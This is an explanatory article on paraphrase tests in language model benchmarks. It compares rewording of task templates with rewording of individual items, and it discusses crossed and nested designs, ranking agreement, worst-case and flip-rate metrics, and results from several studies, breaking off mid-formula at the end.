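# Rewording the task template or rewording each item: paraphrase tests in language model benchmarks

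## What can be reworded in a benchmark prompt?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or requests, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The prompt given to the model usually contains more than the item, because the testing program puts the same text around every item in a task. This text, called the template, includes an instruction, some labels and sometimes a line about the form of the answer. A published score normally comes from one template and one wording of each item, and the model might have scored differently with another wording of either. In a paraphrase test, the researcher measures this difference by rewording part of the prompt while trying to keep its meaning, running the model again and comparing the answers.

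A researcher can reword either the template or the items. In task-level paraphrasing, the researcher rewords the template and applies each new version to every item. In case-level paraphrasing ("case" is another name for an item), every item gets its own set of rewrites. A model can look stable in one kind of test and unstable in the other, so the claim that a model is "sensitive to wording" is hard to use unless the reader knows whether the template or the items were reworded.

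### One question, four prompts

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam with questions from 57 fields. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, the company behind a public ranking of open models, contains the full prompt for one MMLU item on foreign policy. The correct answer of the four options is A, that the 2008 financial crisis damaged support for the American political and economic model. The others concern anger at the United States for exaggerating the crisis, more support for American leadership under President Obama, and less use of the dollar. The table's first row is the original prompt, and the other rows are invented rewordings of it. Curly brackets mark where the program inserts the item.

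| Version | Template | Item text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about us foreign policy. {question} {options} Answer: | How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation? Options A to D |
| (a) Template reworded | Here is an exam question on American foreign policy. Choose the correct option. {question} {options} Answer: | Unchanged |
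| (b) Question reworded | Unchanged | What did the financial crisis of 2008 do to the standing of the United States abroad? Options A to D |
| (c) Both reworded as one request | None | Which of these best describes what the financial crash of 2008 did to America's image in the world? Options A to D. Just give me the letter. |

A researcher can reuse the template in (a) for every other foreign policy item in the exam. The rewrite in (b) fits only this item, and so does the one in (c), which merges the instruction with the question.

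Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, define an instruction template as a string with placeholders for the inputs, and note that the big benchmark collections supply only one template for each task. Even that template can vary between programs that run the same benchmark. Hugging Face compared three widely used programs for running MMLU and found three slightly different prompts. One program puts the label "Question:" before the question. Another does too, but leaves out the line about the topic and adds the label "Choices:". LLaMA-65B scored 0.637 with one program and 0.488 with another. Most of that gap may not come from wording, because the programs also extracted the answers differently. One checked which letter the model produced, while the other compared the probabilities of the four answers written out in full.

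Researchers who deliberately reword templates tend to change very little at a time. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses prompts with an instruction line, the task input, a short rule about the output (a single letter, for multiple-choice questions) and a closing "Answer:". Only the instruction line differs across its three standard versions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires versions of a prompt to share the same task, inserted item, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. If one version calls for step-by-step reasoning and another for a bare answer, the scoring program may read the two outputs differently, or the test may measure a different ability. A change in the score is then no longer an effect of phrasing.

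### Task-level instruction and case-level input

The terms "task-level" and "case-level" follow *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests with eleven wordings of each. According to the paper, earlier work split a prompt into a task-level instruction and a case-level input and varied only the instruction. In the paper's customer service example, the instruction assigns the model the role of a representative who helps people with a website, and the inputs are individual complaints. One customer has been unable to sign in for four days, and another cannot get through the checkout. Someone using a chatbot would put the role and the complaint into one message. Another user might want a story about a rule-breaking five-year-old, for which no task template exists.

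Cao and colleagues make three criticisms of tests that vary only the template. One is that the best instruction may differ from item to item, which an average over the whole test set conceals. They are right about the average, but this is a criticism of how results are reported more than of the test itself. If every template was tested on every item, the data include the answers for each item, and anyone can check whether different templates suit different questions.

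The complaint that such tests never vary the wording of the input is harder to address. Someone has to reword inputs such as the sign-in problem or the question about the financial crisis, then run the model on the new versions, because reanalyzing template data can't show how the model would have responded to them.

The remaining complaint is that real users do not separate the task instruction from the case they want handled, and have no labelled test set on which to find a good instruction. This seems right for a person typing a single request into a chatbot. It applies less to a firm that runs one instruction over thousands of customer messages, because the firm has a real template and somebody chose its wording. Mizrahi and colleagues have such developers in mind when they suggest comparing models using the instruction that works best for each model.

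### Two practices under one name

Case-level paraphrasing can reword the content of an item or only the instruction around it. Cao and colleagues rewrite the whole request, as in version (c). They had GPT-4 produce ten paraphrases of each request, then checked and revised them by hand. In one of their examples, the user gives an email's subject line, "Dermatologists don't like her!", and asks whether the email is spam. Llama-2-7B-chat classified it as likely spam under the original wording and as legitimate under one of the paraphrases. The subject line is identical in both because it is the text to be classified. The paraphrase changed only the instruction and added a label, "Subject:". A rewrite of a whole request can thus amount to a new template used for only one item.

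Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, use a method closer to version (b). They reword only the question stem, the part before the answer options, and leave the template, the options and their order unchanged. GPT-4o mini wrote five versions of each stem. Keeping the options fixed makes scoring simple, since the correct answer keeps its number, but it also limits how the stem can be reworded. For example, another MMLU item has the stem "Glucose is transported into the muscle cell", and each option finishes the sentence, so any rewrite of the stem must still fit the four original endings.

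The two practices are also scored differently. A reworded exam question can be checked against its correct answer, but an open request usually has none, so Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo estimate the probability that the model's response was better than a reference response. A ten-point fall in that score measures something different from a ten-point fall in exam accuracy, even if both follow from "case-level" rewording.

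### Crossed and nested designs

Statisticians call a design crossed when every wording is used with every item, and nested when each wording belongs to only one item. Rewording the template normally gives a crossed design, and rewording the items a nested one. The grid shows invented results for four items with three wordings each. Both halves have the same pattern of right and wrong answers, so only the wordings differ.

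| Item | Crossed: template T1 | Crossed: template T2 | Crossed: template T3 | Nested: rewrites of this item only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 1a right, 1b right, 1c right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | 2a right, 2b wrong, 2c right |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | right | 3a wrong, 3b wrong, 3c right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | 4a right, 4b right, 4c wrong |

In the crossed half, each column shows how one template performs across items. T2 has the same text in all four rows, so its two correct answers out of four can be attributed to that template. With enough items, a researcher can also separate a shared wording effect, where a template raises or lowers scores on all items together, from an item-by-wording effect, where a template helps on one question and hurts on another. Messing's statistical model has a term for each effect. Mizrahi and colleagues use the same kind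 of grid on a far larger scale, running each reworded template on a sample of 100 items per task.

In a nested test, each item has its own rewrites, and these don't correspond across items. Rewrite 2b has no more in common with 3b than with 3c, because the letters record only the order in which the paraphraser produced them. Such a test can show that answers to an item change with its wording, but not that a particular phrasing is bad in general, since no phrasing appears on more than one item. To score the whole exam, Lunardi and colleagues randomly pick one wording of each question, either the original or a rewrite, and compute accuracy on the resulting mix. They repeat this 1,000 times to get a distribution of scores instead of the usual single score.

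Some studies combine features of the two designs. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes its design as nested because it alters the text of each item separately. But one alteration, putting five quotation marks before and after the text, is the same for every item, so it is effectively crossed. The paraphrases are more properly nested, though the methods used to produce them (changing the vocabulary, changing the syntax, or rephrasing freely) also apply to all items. Researchers can use such data to learn whether syntactic paraphrasing tends to lower accuracy, but not whether any one sentence does so in general.

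### The basic scores

Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly under a given wording. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across wordings. A flip occurs when a model answers an item correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. The worst-case score counts only the least successful wording, which the researcher can pick once for the whole task or separately for each item.

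In the crossed half of the grid, accuracy is 75 per cent with T1, 50 per cent with T2 and 75 per cent with T3, a spread of 25 points. Going from T1 to T2 flips only the answer to item 2. The worst-case score is 50 per cent with the worst template for the whole task, T2, but 25 per cent with the worst wording for each item, because only item 1 is answered correctly under all three templates. The per-item score can never exceed the per-template score, and neither can rise as the researcher adds wordings. In a nested design only the per-item score makes sense, because the items share no common wording. RobustAlpacaEval's worst-case score is a per-item score. It takes the lowest of eleven results for each request and averages these over requests, so it is a different statistic from the accuracy of the worst template in another study.

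When a judge grades answers on a scale, defining a flip requires a cut-off. Cao and colleagues call a request sensitive for a given model if its best and worst scores differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Changes that are not paraphrases

A paraphrase is a fluent rewording with the same meaning. Many tests of "prompt sensitivity" mix paraphrases with other changes, and studies name these changes inconsistently. *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025), a tool that generates versions of prompts, classes typing errors, extra spaces, odd capitals and altered punctuation as formatting. It can apply these changes to any part of a prompt. It can also add context to an item, such as a sentence about young lovers from feuding families before the question of who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Its paraphrase function, however, is for the instruction, so out of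 the box the tool paraphrases at the task level and alters the question itself only through formatting changes and added context.

Formatting, narrowly defined, covers labels and layout. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) includes changes such as renaming options A and B to I and II, and updating the instruction to match if it mentions them. Reordering changes only the positions of the options, not their wording. A model that tends to favour the first option could then change its answer even if it has no difficulty with the language, which is why Lunardi and colleagues kept the order fixed.

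Cao and colleagues require a reworded prompt to be fluent. They expect a model to do worse on a prompt with deleted words or shuffled sentences, because the prompt is faulty, but see no such justification for a lower score on a well-formed sentence with the same meaning. Romanou and colleagues call a change "semantics-preserving" if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it, so even a question full of typing errors qualifies. This definition suits a study of how models cope with careless users, but a single figure for all such changes is a poor measure of the effect of paraphrase. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most damaging alteration at the level of single words and spaces lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points on average across six multiple-choice benchmarks, while the most damaging kind of paraphrase lowered it by about 0.4.

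## What does rewording the task template show?

To test a model's sensitivity to the template, a researcher collects many wordings of the instruction, discards any that no longer describe the task, and runs the model with each of the others on the same items. This gives many accuracy scores for one model on one task, and the researcher has to choose how to summarize them. Mizrahi and colleagues were the first to do this on a large scale, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. They tested sixteen open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters and four OpenAI models, of which GPT-3.5-Turbo was the newest. These models are now outdated, but later researchers have reused the study's thresholds and even its data, so it is still a good example of the method.

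### Writing and checking the templates

The tasks came from three collections. Ten were simple language exercises from LMENTRY, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter. Fifteen came from BIG-bench Hard, a set on which models of the time did worse than the average person, and fourteen tasks from various fields came from BIG-bench Lite. For the first two collections, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the new templates. It either rephrased the original instruction or first described the task and then wrote instructions from the description.

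One of the researchers read all roughly 5,000 results and threw out the faulty ones, about 10 per cent for LMENTRY and 16 per cent for BIG-bench Hard. The paper gives averages of 240 and 175 checked templates per task, though its counts of accepted templates average about 219 and 147.

Checking the templates by hand made little difference. The researchers ranked the models with and without the faulty templates and got almost identical rankings (a correlation of about 0.95 or higher, excluding one task with an apparent scoring error). They conclude that others can skip the manual check. That seems safe with a couple of hundred templates, where a few bad ones have little effect on the ranking, but in a test with only five, one bad template could decide the result.

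### How scores and rankings moved

Some very small edits had large effects. When "excludes" became "lacks" in the instruction to write a word without a certain letter, Flan-T5-large lost 28 points of accuracy on average and Flan-T5-XL, a larger model of the same family, gained 46. In a task asking which of two words is longer, putting quotation marks around the words raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 4 to 70 per cent, though this edit changes formatting more than wording. The 4 per cent figure is suspicious, since guessing would get about half of the questions right. The scoring program may have been rejecting answers because of their form.

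To measure agreement between rankings, Mizrahi and colleagues use Kendall's W, a statistic that treats each template as a judge who ranks the models. With m templates and n models, and with Rᵢ as the sum of the ranks that model i receives, the formula is

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m² × (n³ − n)),

where R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order and falls towards 0 as the orders lose any relation to each other. The researchers call agreement strong only from about 0.85.

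| Collection | Tasks | Who wrote the new templates | Range of W across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | 10 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | People, 7 to 12 per task | 0.32 to 0.91 |

On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first of eleven with one template and ninth with another. In 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written templates, there were two templates whose rankings disagreed on more pairs of models than they agreed on. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers were looking for the worst pair of templates among more than 10,000 for each task. The low values of W on LMENTRY are stronger evidence because they are calculated from all the templates.

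Rankings also shifted on most tasks with the human-written BIG-bench Lite templates, though agreement was strong on three of the fourteen. Another research group had written these templates after the models were trained. This addresses the possible objections that some models handle GPT-3.5-Turbo's odd style badly, and that some wordings had an advantage because they were in the models' training data.

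### Which score should be reported?

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use it. In the table, a₁ to aₖ are a model's accuracies on one task with k different templates.

| Metric | Formula | Intended user |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (MaxP) | max(a₁, …, aₖ) | A developer who will build one fixed template into a product |
| Average (AvgP) | (a₁ + … + aₖ) / k | A model's makers, reporting how it copes with varied wording |
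| Saturation (Sat) | 1 − (MaxP − AvgP) | Used to compute the combined score |
| Combined performance score (CPS) | Sat × MaxP | Someone choosing a model for a chatbot or a platform with many tasks |

The choice of metric can change which model looks best. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for the highest maximum, 0.74, but its average was only 0.17, which gives it a saturation of 0.43 and a combined score of about 0.32. A hypothetical model with a maximum of 0.50 and an average of 0.45 would have a combined score of about 0.48. Falcon would still be the better choice for a firm with the resources to search for a good rhyming template, but not for a chatbot company whose customers write their own instructions. Across LMENTRY as a whole, models built on LLaMA did about as well as those built on T5 on the maximum but worse on the average, because they got almost no answers right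 with many of the templates.

For most tasks, the three best models under the benchmark's original template were not the three best by maximum or average score over the paraphrases. The four OpenAI models scored higher with the original template than their estimated average over the paraphrases in 72.5 per cent of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, the difference was 21 points on average.

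The maximum needs more care than the average because luck inflates it. If a model guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions with each of 150 templates, its real accuracy is always 50 per cent, but its best template will typically score about 63 per cent. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to confirm the winning template on fresh items. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) illustrates how unreliable a small test can be. With 50 items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rankings of the same templates under different random seeds correlated at only 0.46 to 0.76, depending on the model. With 200 items, the rankings agreed better but still far from perfectly.

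### Estimating answers that nobody ran

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a full test with 100 templates needs 1.4 million answers from each model. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* that a researcher can skip nearly all of them. Their method, PromptEval, depends on the crossed design, in which every template can be used with every item. A researcher can use a template's results on a few items to estimate how it would do on the rest, provided that results from other templates indicate how hard the remaining items are.

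PromptEval borrows its model from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here templates take the place of the students. Each template i has a quality θᵢ and each item j a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

For example, with a template of quality 0, the model would have a 73 per cent chance of answering an easy item (difficulty −1) correctly and a 27 per cent chance on a hard one (difficulty 1). With a template of quality 0.5, the chances would rise to 82 and 38 per cent.

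The researcher first uses a program to choose which cells of the grid to run. At each step, the program picks one of the templates with the fewest results so far and one of the least-used items, which spreads the runs evenly across templates and items. It then fits the template qualities and item difficulties to the answers with an ordinary logistic regression, which takes a few seconds on a laptop. To estimate a template's accuracy, it adds the number of correct answers observed to the predicted probabilities for the skipped items, then divides by the total number of items. More complex versions also use the text of the templates, so that results for one template can help estimate the accuracy of similar ones.

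Polo and colleagues tested the method on grids for which they already had all the answers, including Mizrahi and colleagues' data. On MMLU, the number of answers needed to run two templates in full was enough to estimate the distribution of scores over 100 templates accurately. In most cases, 200 answers per task were enough for a good estimate of the median, which reduces the number of answers needed more than a hundredfold. On BIG-bench Hard, 200 answers are about 1 per cent of the grid. Estimating scores for the best and worst templates takes more data, so the method is less efficient for finding a worst-case score.

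The formula has no term for a template that suits one item but not another, so the better template in the example, which helps on both items, would have to help on every other item too. This is plainly false of real models, as the edits above suggest. The error has a limited effect on estimates of a template's average over many items, because departures in both directions tend to cancel. It would matter much more if someone used the predictions to find which questions a particular template spoils.

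This method also works only if templates share items, and in some benchmarks they don't. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' work, gives each item only one of ten possible pairs of templates. A difference between two pairs could come from the items, so the paper does not claim that any template is more stable than another. The problem is worse when every item is rewritten separately, because each rewrite is used with only one item.

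Polo and colleagues also used their full MMLU grid, with 15 open models, to measure the effect of templates on that exam. The templates differed mainly in format, such as dashes and colons, so this is only indirect evidence about paraphrase. Averaged over all 57 subjects, each model's scores were fairly close across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every one. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template was typically around 10 points. Smaller samples explain some of this, since a subject has only about 250 questions on average. But the best templates also often differed between subjects, so part of each template's effect averaged out over the whole exam.

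A researcher may not need 100 templates. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of prompt sensitivity, compared 12 templates with over 100 on ARC-Challenge, a science exam. The variance and the consistency of rankings were closely matched between the two sets.

### Code benchmarks

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, applied the method to programming. They tested ten open models on eight tasks, such as predicting a program's output and writing test cases, with 100 templates for each task. Prompts for code are long and have several labelled sections, so the researchers split each template into parts and had GPT-4o alter one part at a time. The results mix the effects of paraphrase and formatting, because an alteration could rephrase a sentence, rename a section label or change the label's capitalization.

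They report "substantial" variation in 24 per cent of the combinations of model and task, meaning that the original template's score lay more than one standard deviation from the average over all templates. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the standard deviation is calculated from each model's own scores, so a model whose scores hardly moved could still pass the threshold. And if the original template's score were simply a random draw from a bell curve, it would lie that far from the average about 32 per cent of the time. Their other measure is more informative. In 39 per cent of combinations, the best template raised the score by more than a tenth of its original value, although some of that gain will be luck because it comes from the best of 100 templates.

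Rankings of the ten models held up better than on LMENTRY. Pan and colleagues found a W of at least 0.83 on seven of the eight tasks, probably because some of the models were much better than others. On the eighth, which asks whether a piece of code contains a defect, W was 0.30. In the examples they give from this task, models score between 0.42 and 0.58, close to guessing, so the models may have differed little in their ability to do it. Agreement also fell on several tasks when Pan and colleagues compared only the three sizes of CodeLlama. Rewording the template is most likely to change a ranking when the models are close.

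The best templates differed from model to model. Changing "Your test method should begin with:" to "Initiate your test method with:" lowered CodeLlama-13B's score from 0.78 to 0.46 but raised Mistral-7B's from 0.50 to 0.55. The lists of the ten best templates for two models shared, on average, between 5 and 12 per cent of their combined entries, depending on the task. Two lists drawn at random would share about 5 per cent. A benchmark that uses one "good" template for every model is therefore likely to favour some models, and there is no easy way to tell which.

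### Are some kinds of rewording better than others?

Good templates differ greatly between models, but some kinds of change may still help in general. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, which sorts paraphrases into 26 linguistic types, including changes of vocabulary, sentence structure and word form. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 rewrote the instructions of 120 tasks once for each type. Five open models of that year, from Gemma 7B to Command R+, then answered 200 items per task with each version.

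Rewording the template typically had a small effect. The median gain was 1.26 per cent for changes of vocabulary and 1.19 per cent for changes of sentence structure, and losses were of similar size. Effects on individual tasks and models were much larger, and their direction varied. On summarization tasks, changes of word form improved Command R+'s results by 23.6 per cent and worsened those of LLaMA 3 8B by 16.4 per cent. The study therefore offers little support for a general rule about how to phrase instructions, although Wahle and colleagues recommend particular types of rewording for particular kinds of task.

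In one example of a successful change in vocabulary, the original instruction was to determine how people feel about a text, and the improved one was to determine whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. Only the improved instruction lists the permitted answers, so the gain may come from the added information rather than the phrasing.

### Tests from 2026

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found that larger models were not reliably less sensitive to changes in the prompt, among ten small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, accuracy varied by 8 points across four versions of the prompt for Phi-4-mini and by 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice as large. The correlation between model size and this spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks, and with ten models none of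 these values is distinguishable from zero. Only one of the four versions was a plain paraphrase, and the comparison excluded a fifth version because the scoring program had misread most of the answers.

Two other studies include much stronger models, but neither isolates the effect of paraphrasing. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave several models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special instruction, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 per cent in all three conditions, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0. One would expect such small differences on an exam that the models have nearly mastered, because hardly any questions are borderline enough for a change of instruction to affect whether a model answers correctly.

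*AlienBench* (2026) tests newer models, and its scores have more room to vary. The model describes a creature from another planet, and judges score how much it differs from familiar creatures. Across the original prompt and five rewordings written by hand, GPT-6 Astra's mean score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Claude scored higher under four of the six wordings and GPT-6 Astra under the other two. One of the rewordings drops the instruction to imagine, which could reasonably lead to a different kind of description. The results still make it hard to claim that wording doesn't affect the newest models, but because a creative task has no correct answer, they can't show how often a reworded template would make such a model get a question wrong.

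### What the template scores miss

A template can have large effects that vanish from its average. If it spoils ten questions and rescues ten others, its accuracy stays the same. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures how much instability gets lost in this way. For each item, Sadrieh takes the gap between the best and worst result over all templates and averages these gaps to get a local span. The global span is the ordinary spread between templates. The share of instability that no fixed ranking of templates can explain is

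ρ = 1 − global span / local span.

In the four-item grid used earlier to explain crossed designs, the spread between templates was 25 points, but three of the four items had a right answer under one template and a wrong one under another, so the local span is 75 points and ρ is two thirds. On eleven datasets with human-written templates, Sadrieh found that ρ averaged 54 per cent for four small models he had fine-tuned. It ranged from about 15 per cent on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task on which a few templates were bad for nearly every item, to more than 70 per cent on some tests of inference and word meaning. A model that guesses will also have a high ρ, because its answers change from template to template at random, so a high value doesn't always mean that particular templates suit particular items.

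Sadrieh found effects that cancel out in the averages by summarizing the same answers differently. Adding templates would not have revealed them, because it only makes the average more precise.

Problems with the wording of the items are harder to detect by rewording the template. Suppose an exam question contains an ambiguous phrase and a model misreads it. Changing "Answer the following question" to "Choose the correct option" leaves that phrase in place, so the model will probably be wrong again. If it is wrong under 100 templates, PromptEval would give the item a high difficulty, just as it would if the model did not know the subject. A measure of variance would even count the item in favour of the model, because the model's answers never change. Sadrieh noticed this effect and left out items that a model fails under every template. This stops consistent failure from being counted as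 stability, but it also excludes the misread question. A model might also answer correctly under every template because it recognizes the exact text of the question, and fail if the question were reworded.

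## What does rewording every item show?

A researcher has to reword the questions themselves to find those that a model can answer only in their original wording, or misreads only in that wording. Running the model on the original and all the rewrites then gives several answers for each item.

In most of these studies, rewording the items changes accuracy on the whole benchmark by only a few points, but models get a much larger share of items right under some wordings and wrong under others. The size of that share depends on the questions, the model and, to a surprising degree, how the researchers count such items.

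### The main studies

Cao and colleagues (2024) tested rewordings of everyday requests, and Lunardi and colleagues (2025) used about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Multiple choice limits how much an answer can vary, so *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used free-answer questions from SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception), GSM8K, and MATH-500 (competition problems). Their October follow-up, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (2026), adds MMLU and BFCL, a test of whether a model calls software tools correctly.

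In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two versions of GPT-4 each rewrite every request once in AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, two collections of open-ended requests, then checked the rewrites by hand. They also ran 12 hand-written templates on four exams. This part is task-level paraphrasing, even though they score it item by item.

| Study | Items | Wordings per item, with the original | Models | Scoring |
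|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Everyday requests | 11 | 7 | GPT-4 Turbo compares the response with a reference |
| Zhuo and colleagues, rewritten requests | 1,305 open requests | 3 | 5 | GPT-4 compares the response with a reference |
| Lunardi and colleagues | About 53,000 questions from six exams | 6 | 34 | Option chosen |
| Faghih and colleagues, *Same Question* | 2,781 questions from four sets | About 9 on GSM8K | 13 | Right, wrong or (for factual questions) not attempted |
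| Faghih and colleagues, *Revealing* | 3,331 items from six sets | Median of 7 to 10 | 18 to 21 per set | Right or wrong |

The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.4-Mini, which is small by current standards, so the results may overstate how unstable the best models of late 2026 are.

### How many questions get more than one answer?

Lunardi and colleagues counted how many different options a model chose across the six wordings of each question. Averaged over the 34 models, 15 to 30 per cent of questions got more than one answer, depending on the exam. Most of these got exactly two. Between 1.6 and 4.8 per cent got three, and fewer than 1 per cent got all four. The models were least consistent on RACE, a reading test, and OpenBookQA, a science test that requires some reasoning.

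These figures include changes from one wrong option to another, which don't affect the score, so they do not show how often a right answer became wrong. Accuracy on MMLU did tend to fall. Of the 34 models, 28 scored higher with the original wording than with a typical random mix of wordings, five scored about the same and one scored lower.

### Measuring instability item by item

Faghih and colleagues use several measures that sound alike but can give very different numbers. The next table shows invented results for five questions, each asked in its original wording and in four rewrites. R means the model answered correctly, W that it answered incorrectly and D that it declined to answer.

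| Item i | Original | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 | Rewrite 3 | Rewrite 4 | Share right, aᵢ | Most common label, Mᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R | R | R | R | 1 | R |
| 2 | R | W | W | R | W | 0.4 | W |
| 3 | W | R | R | R | W | 0.6 | R |
| 4 | W | D | D | D | W | 0 | D |
| 5 | W | W | W | W | W | 0 | W |

The measures below use N for the number of items and Lᵢ for the label of the answer to the original wording of item i.

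| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of items with Lᵢ = R | 2/5 = 40% |
| Average accuracy | (a₁ + … + a_N) / N | 2/5 = 40% |
| Majority accuracy | Share of items with Mᵢ = R | 2/5 = 40% |
| Any-correct accuracy | Share of items with aᵢ > 0 | 3/5 = 60% |
| All-correct accuracy | Share of items with aᵢ = 1 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Mismatch rate | Share of items with Lᵢ ≠ Mᵢ | 3/5 = 60% |
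| Conflict rate | Share of items with at least two different labels | 3/5 = 60% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | P(Mᵢ ≠ R, given Lᵢ = R) | 1/2 = 50% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | P(Mᵢ = R, given Lᵢ ≠ R) | 1/3 = 33% |

When each answer is scored as either right or wrong, all-correct accuracy is the per-item worst-case score and any-correct accuracy is the per-item best-case score. The researchers call the conflict rate the "non-determinism rate", which is misleading because they set the models to always pick the most probable next word.

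The mismatch rate and the flip rates compare the original answer with the most common label. If a model answers the original and only three of its four rewrites correctly, these measures record no change, but the item still counts towards the conflict rate and fails the all-correct test.

The flip rates also have different denominators. The right-to-wrong rate covers only questions that the model got right in their original wording, and the wrong-to-right rate covers only those it got wrong. A strong model may get very few wrong. Qwen-3 4B with reasoning turned on has a wrong-to-right rate of 100 per cent on MATH-500, but it got only one original question wrong.

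### Small changes in accuracy, many changed answers

Across the 13 models and four datasets, average accuracy was usually within 5 points of original accuracy, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. The mismatch rate reached 23 per cent and the conflict rate 47 per cent. The TruthfulQA results, given as percentages, illustrate the pattern.

| Model | Original | Average | Any-correct | All-correct | Mismatch | Flips, right to wrong | Flips, wrong to right |
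|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 44.1 | 13.7 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 16.4 | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 30.9 | 28.8 | 47.8 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 26.9 | 6.0 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 37.4 | 7.0 | 23.1 | 33.8 | 6.9 |

GPT-4.1 answered about three quarters of the questions correctly in their original wording, but only 58.5 per cent correctly in every wording. Treating the usual score as the share of questions the model answers reliably would overestimate that share by 18 points.

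The highest mismatch and conflict rates need more careful interpretation, because many of the changes behind them do not involve a right answer. On the factual questions, a switch between a wrong answer and a refusal counts as a change, as with item 4 in the example. Such switches make up about half of the 23.1 per cent mismatch for Qwen-3 1.7B in the table, and almost all of its 47 per cent conflict rate on SimpleQA, where it got only 2.4 per cent of the questions right under any rewrite. Whether a model guesses or refuses matters to its users, but this is a different problem from a model answering a question correctly under one wording and not under another.

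On GSM8K, Qwen-3 0.6B had a similar conflict rate, and most of those conflicts were between right and wrong answers. However, the paper gives two incompatible sets of all-correct figures for the mathematics problems, such as 70.0 and 87.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. The all-correct figures for TruthfulQA and SimpleQA are consistent throughout the paper, so they are safer to use.

### Does one right answer show that the model knows?

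Faghih and colleagues interpret any-correct accuracy as the model's "latent" knowledge. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer to an open question, so one correct answer across the wordings is strong evidence that the model has the information. This is reasonable for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", which has thousands of possible answers.

On multiple-choice tests, any-correct accuracy (the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording) can't be taken as the share of questions the model knows. A program that guesses at random among four options has an 87 per cent chance of being right at least once in seven attempts (1 − 0.75⁷). The follow-up study uses a median of seven wordings per MMLU question, and the median model's any-correct accuracy is also 87 per cent. The match is a coincidence, because real models don't guess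 at random on every question.

A model that knows the answer to a question might be able to retrieve it by rewording the question for itself. Faghih and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by having seven models write several paraphrases of each question before answering it. Six of the seven got more questions right, but most of them also got many more wrong, because they declined less often. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent right and from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent wrong. GPT-4.1, however, gained 2.4 points in right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. For most of the models, the technique seems mainly to have encouraged guessing.

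### A sensitivity score for each item

The measures so far take the original wording as a reference point or count only whether an item's wordings ever disagree. Zhuo and colleagues instead measure how much they disagree, giving every wording equal weight. If an item has m wordings and Y(p) is the score of the answer to wording p, the item's sensitivity is the average difference over all pairs of wordings:

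S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / (m(m − 1)/2).

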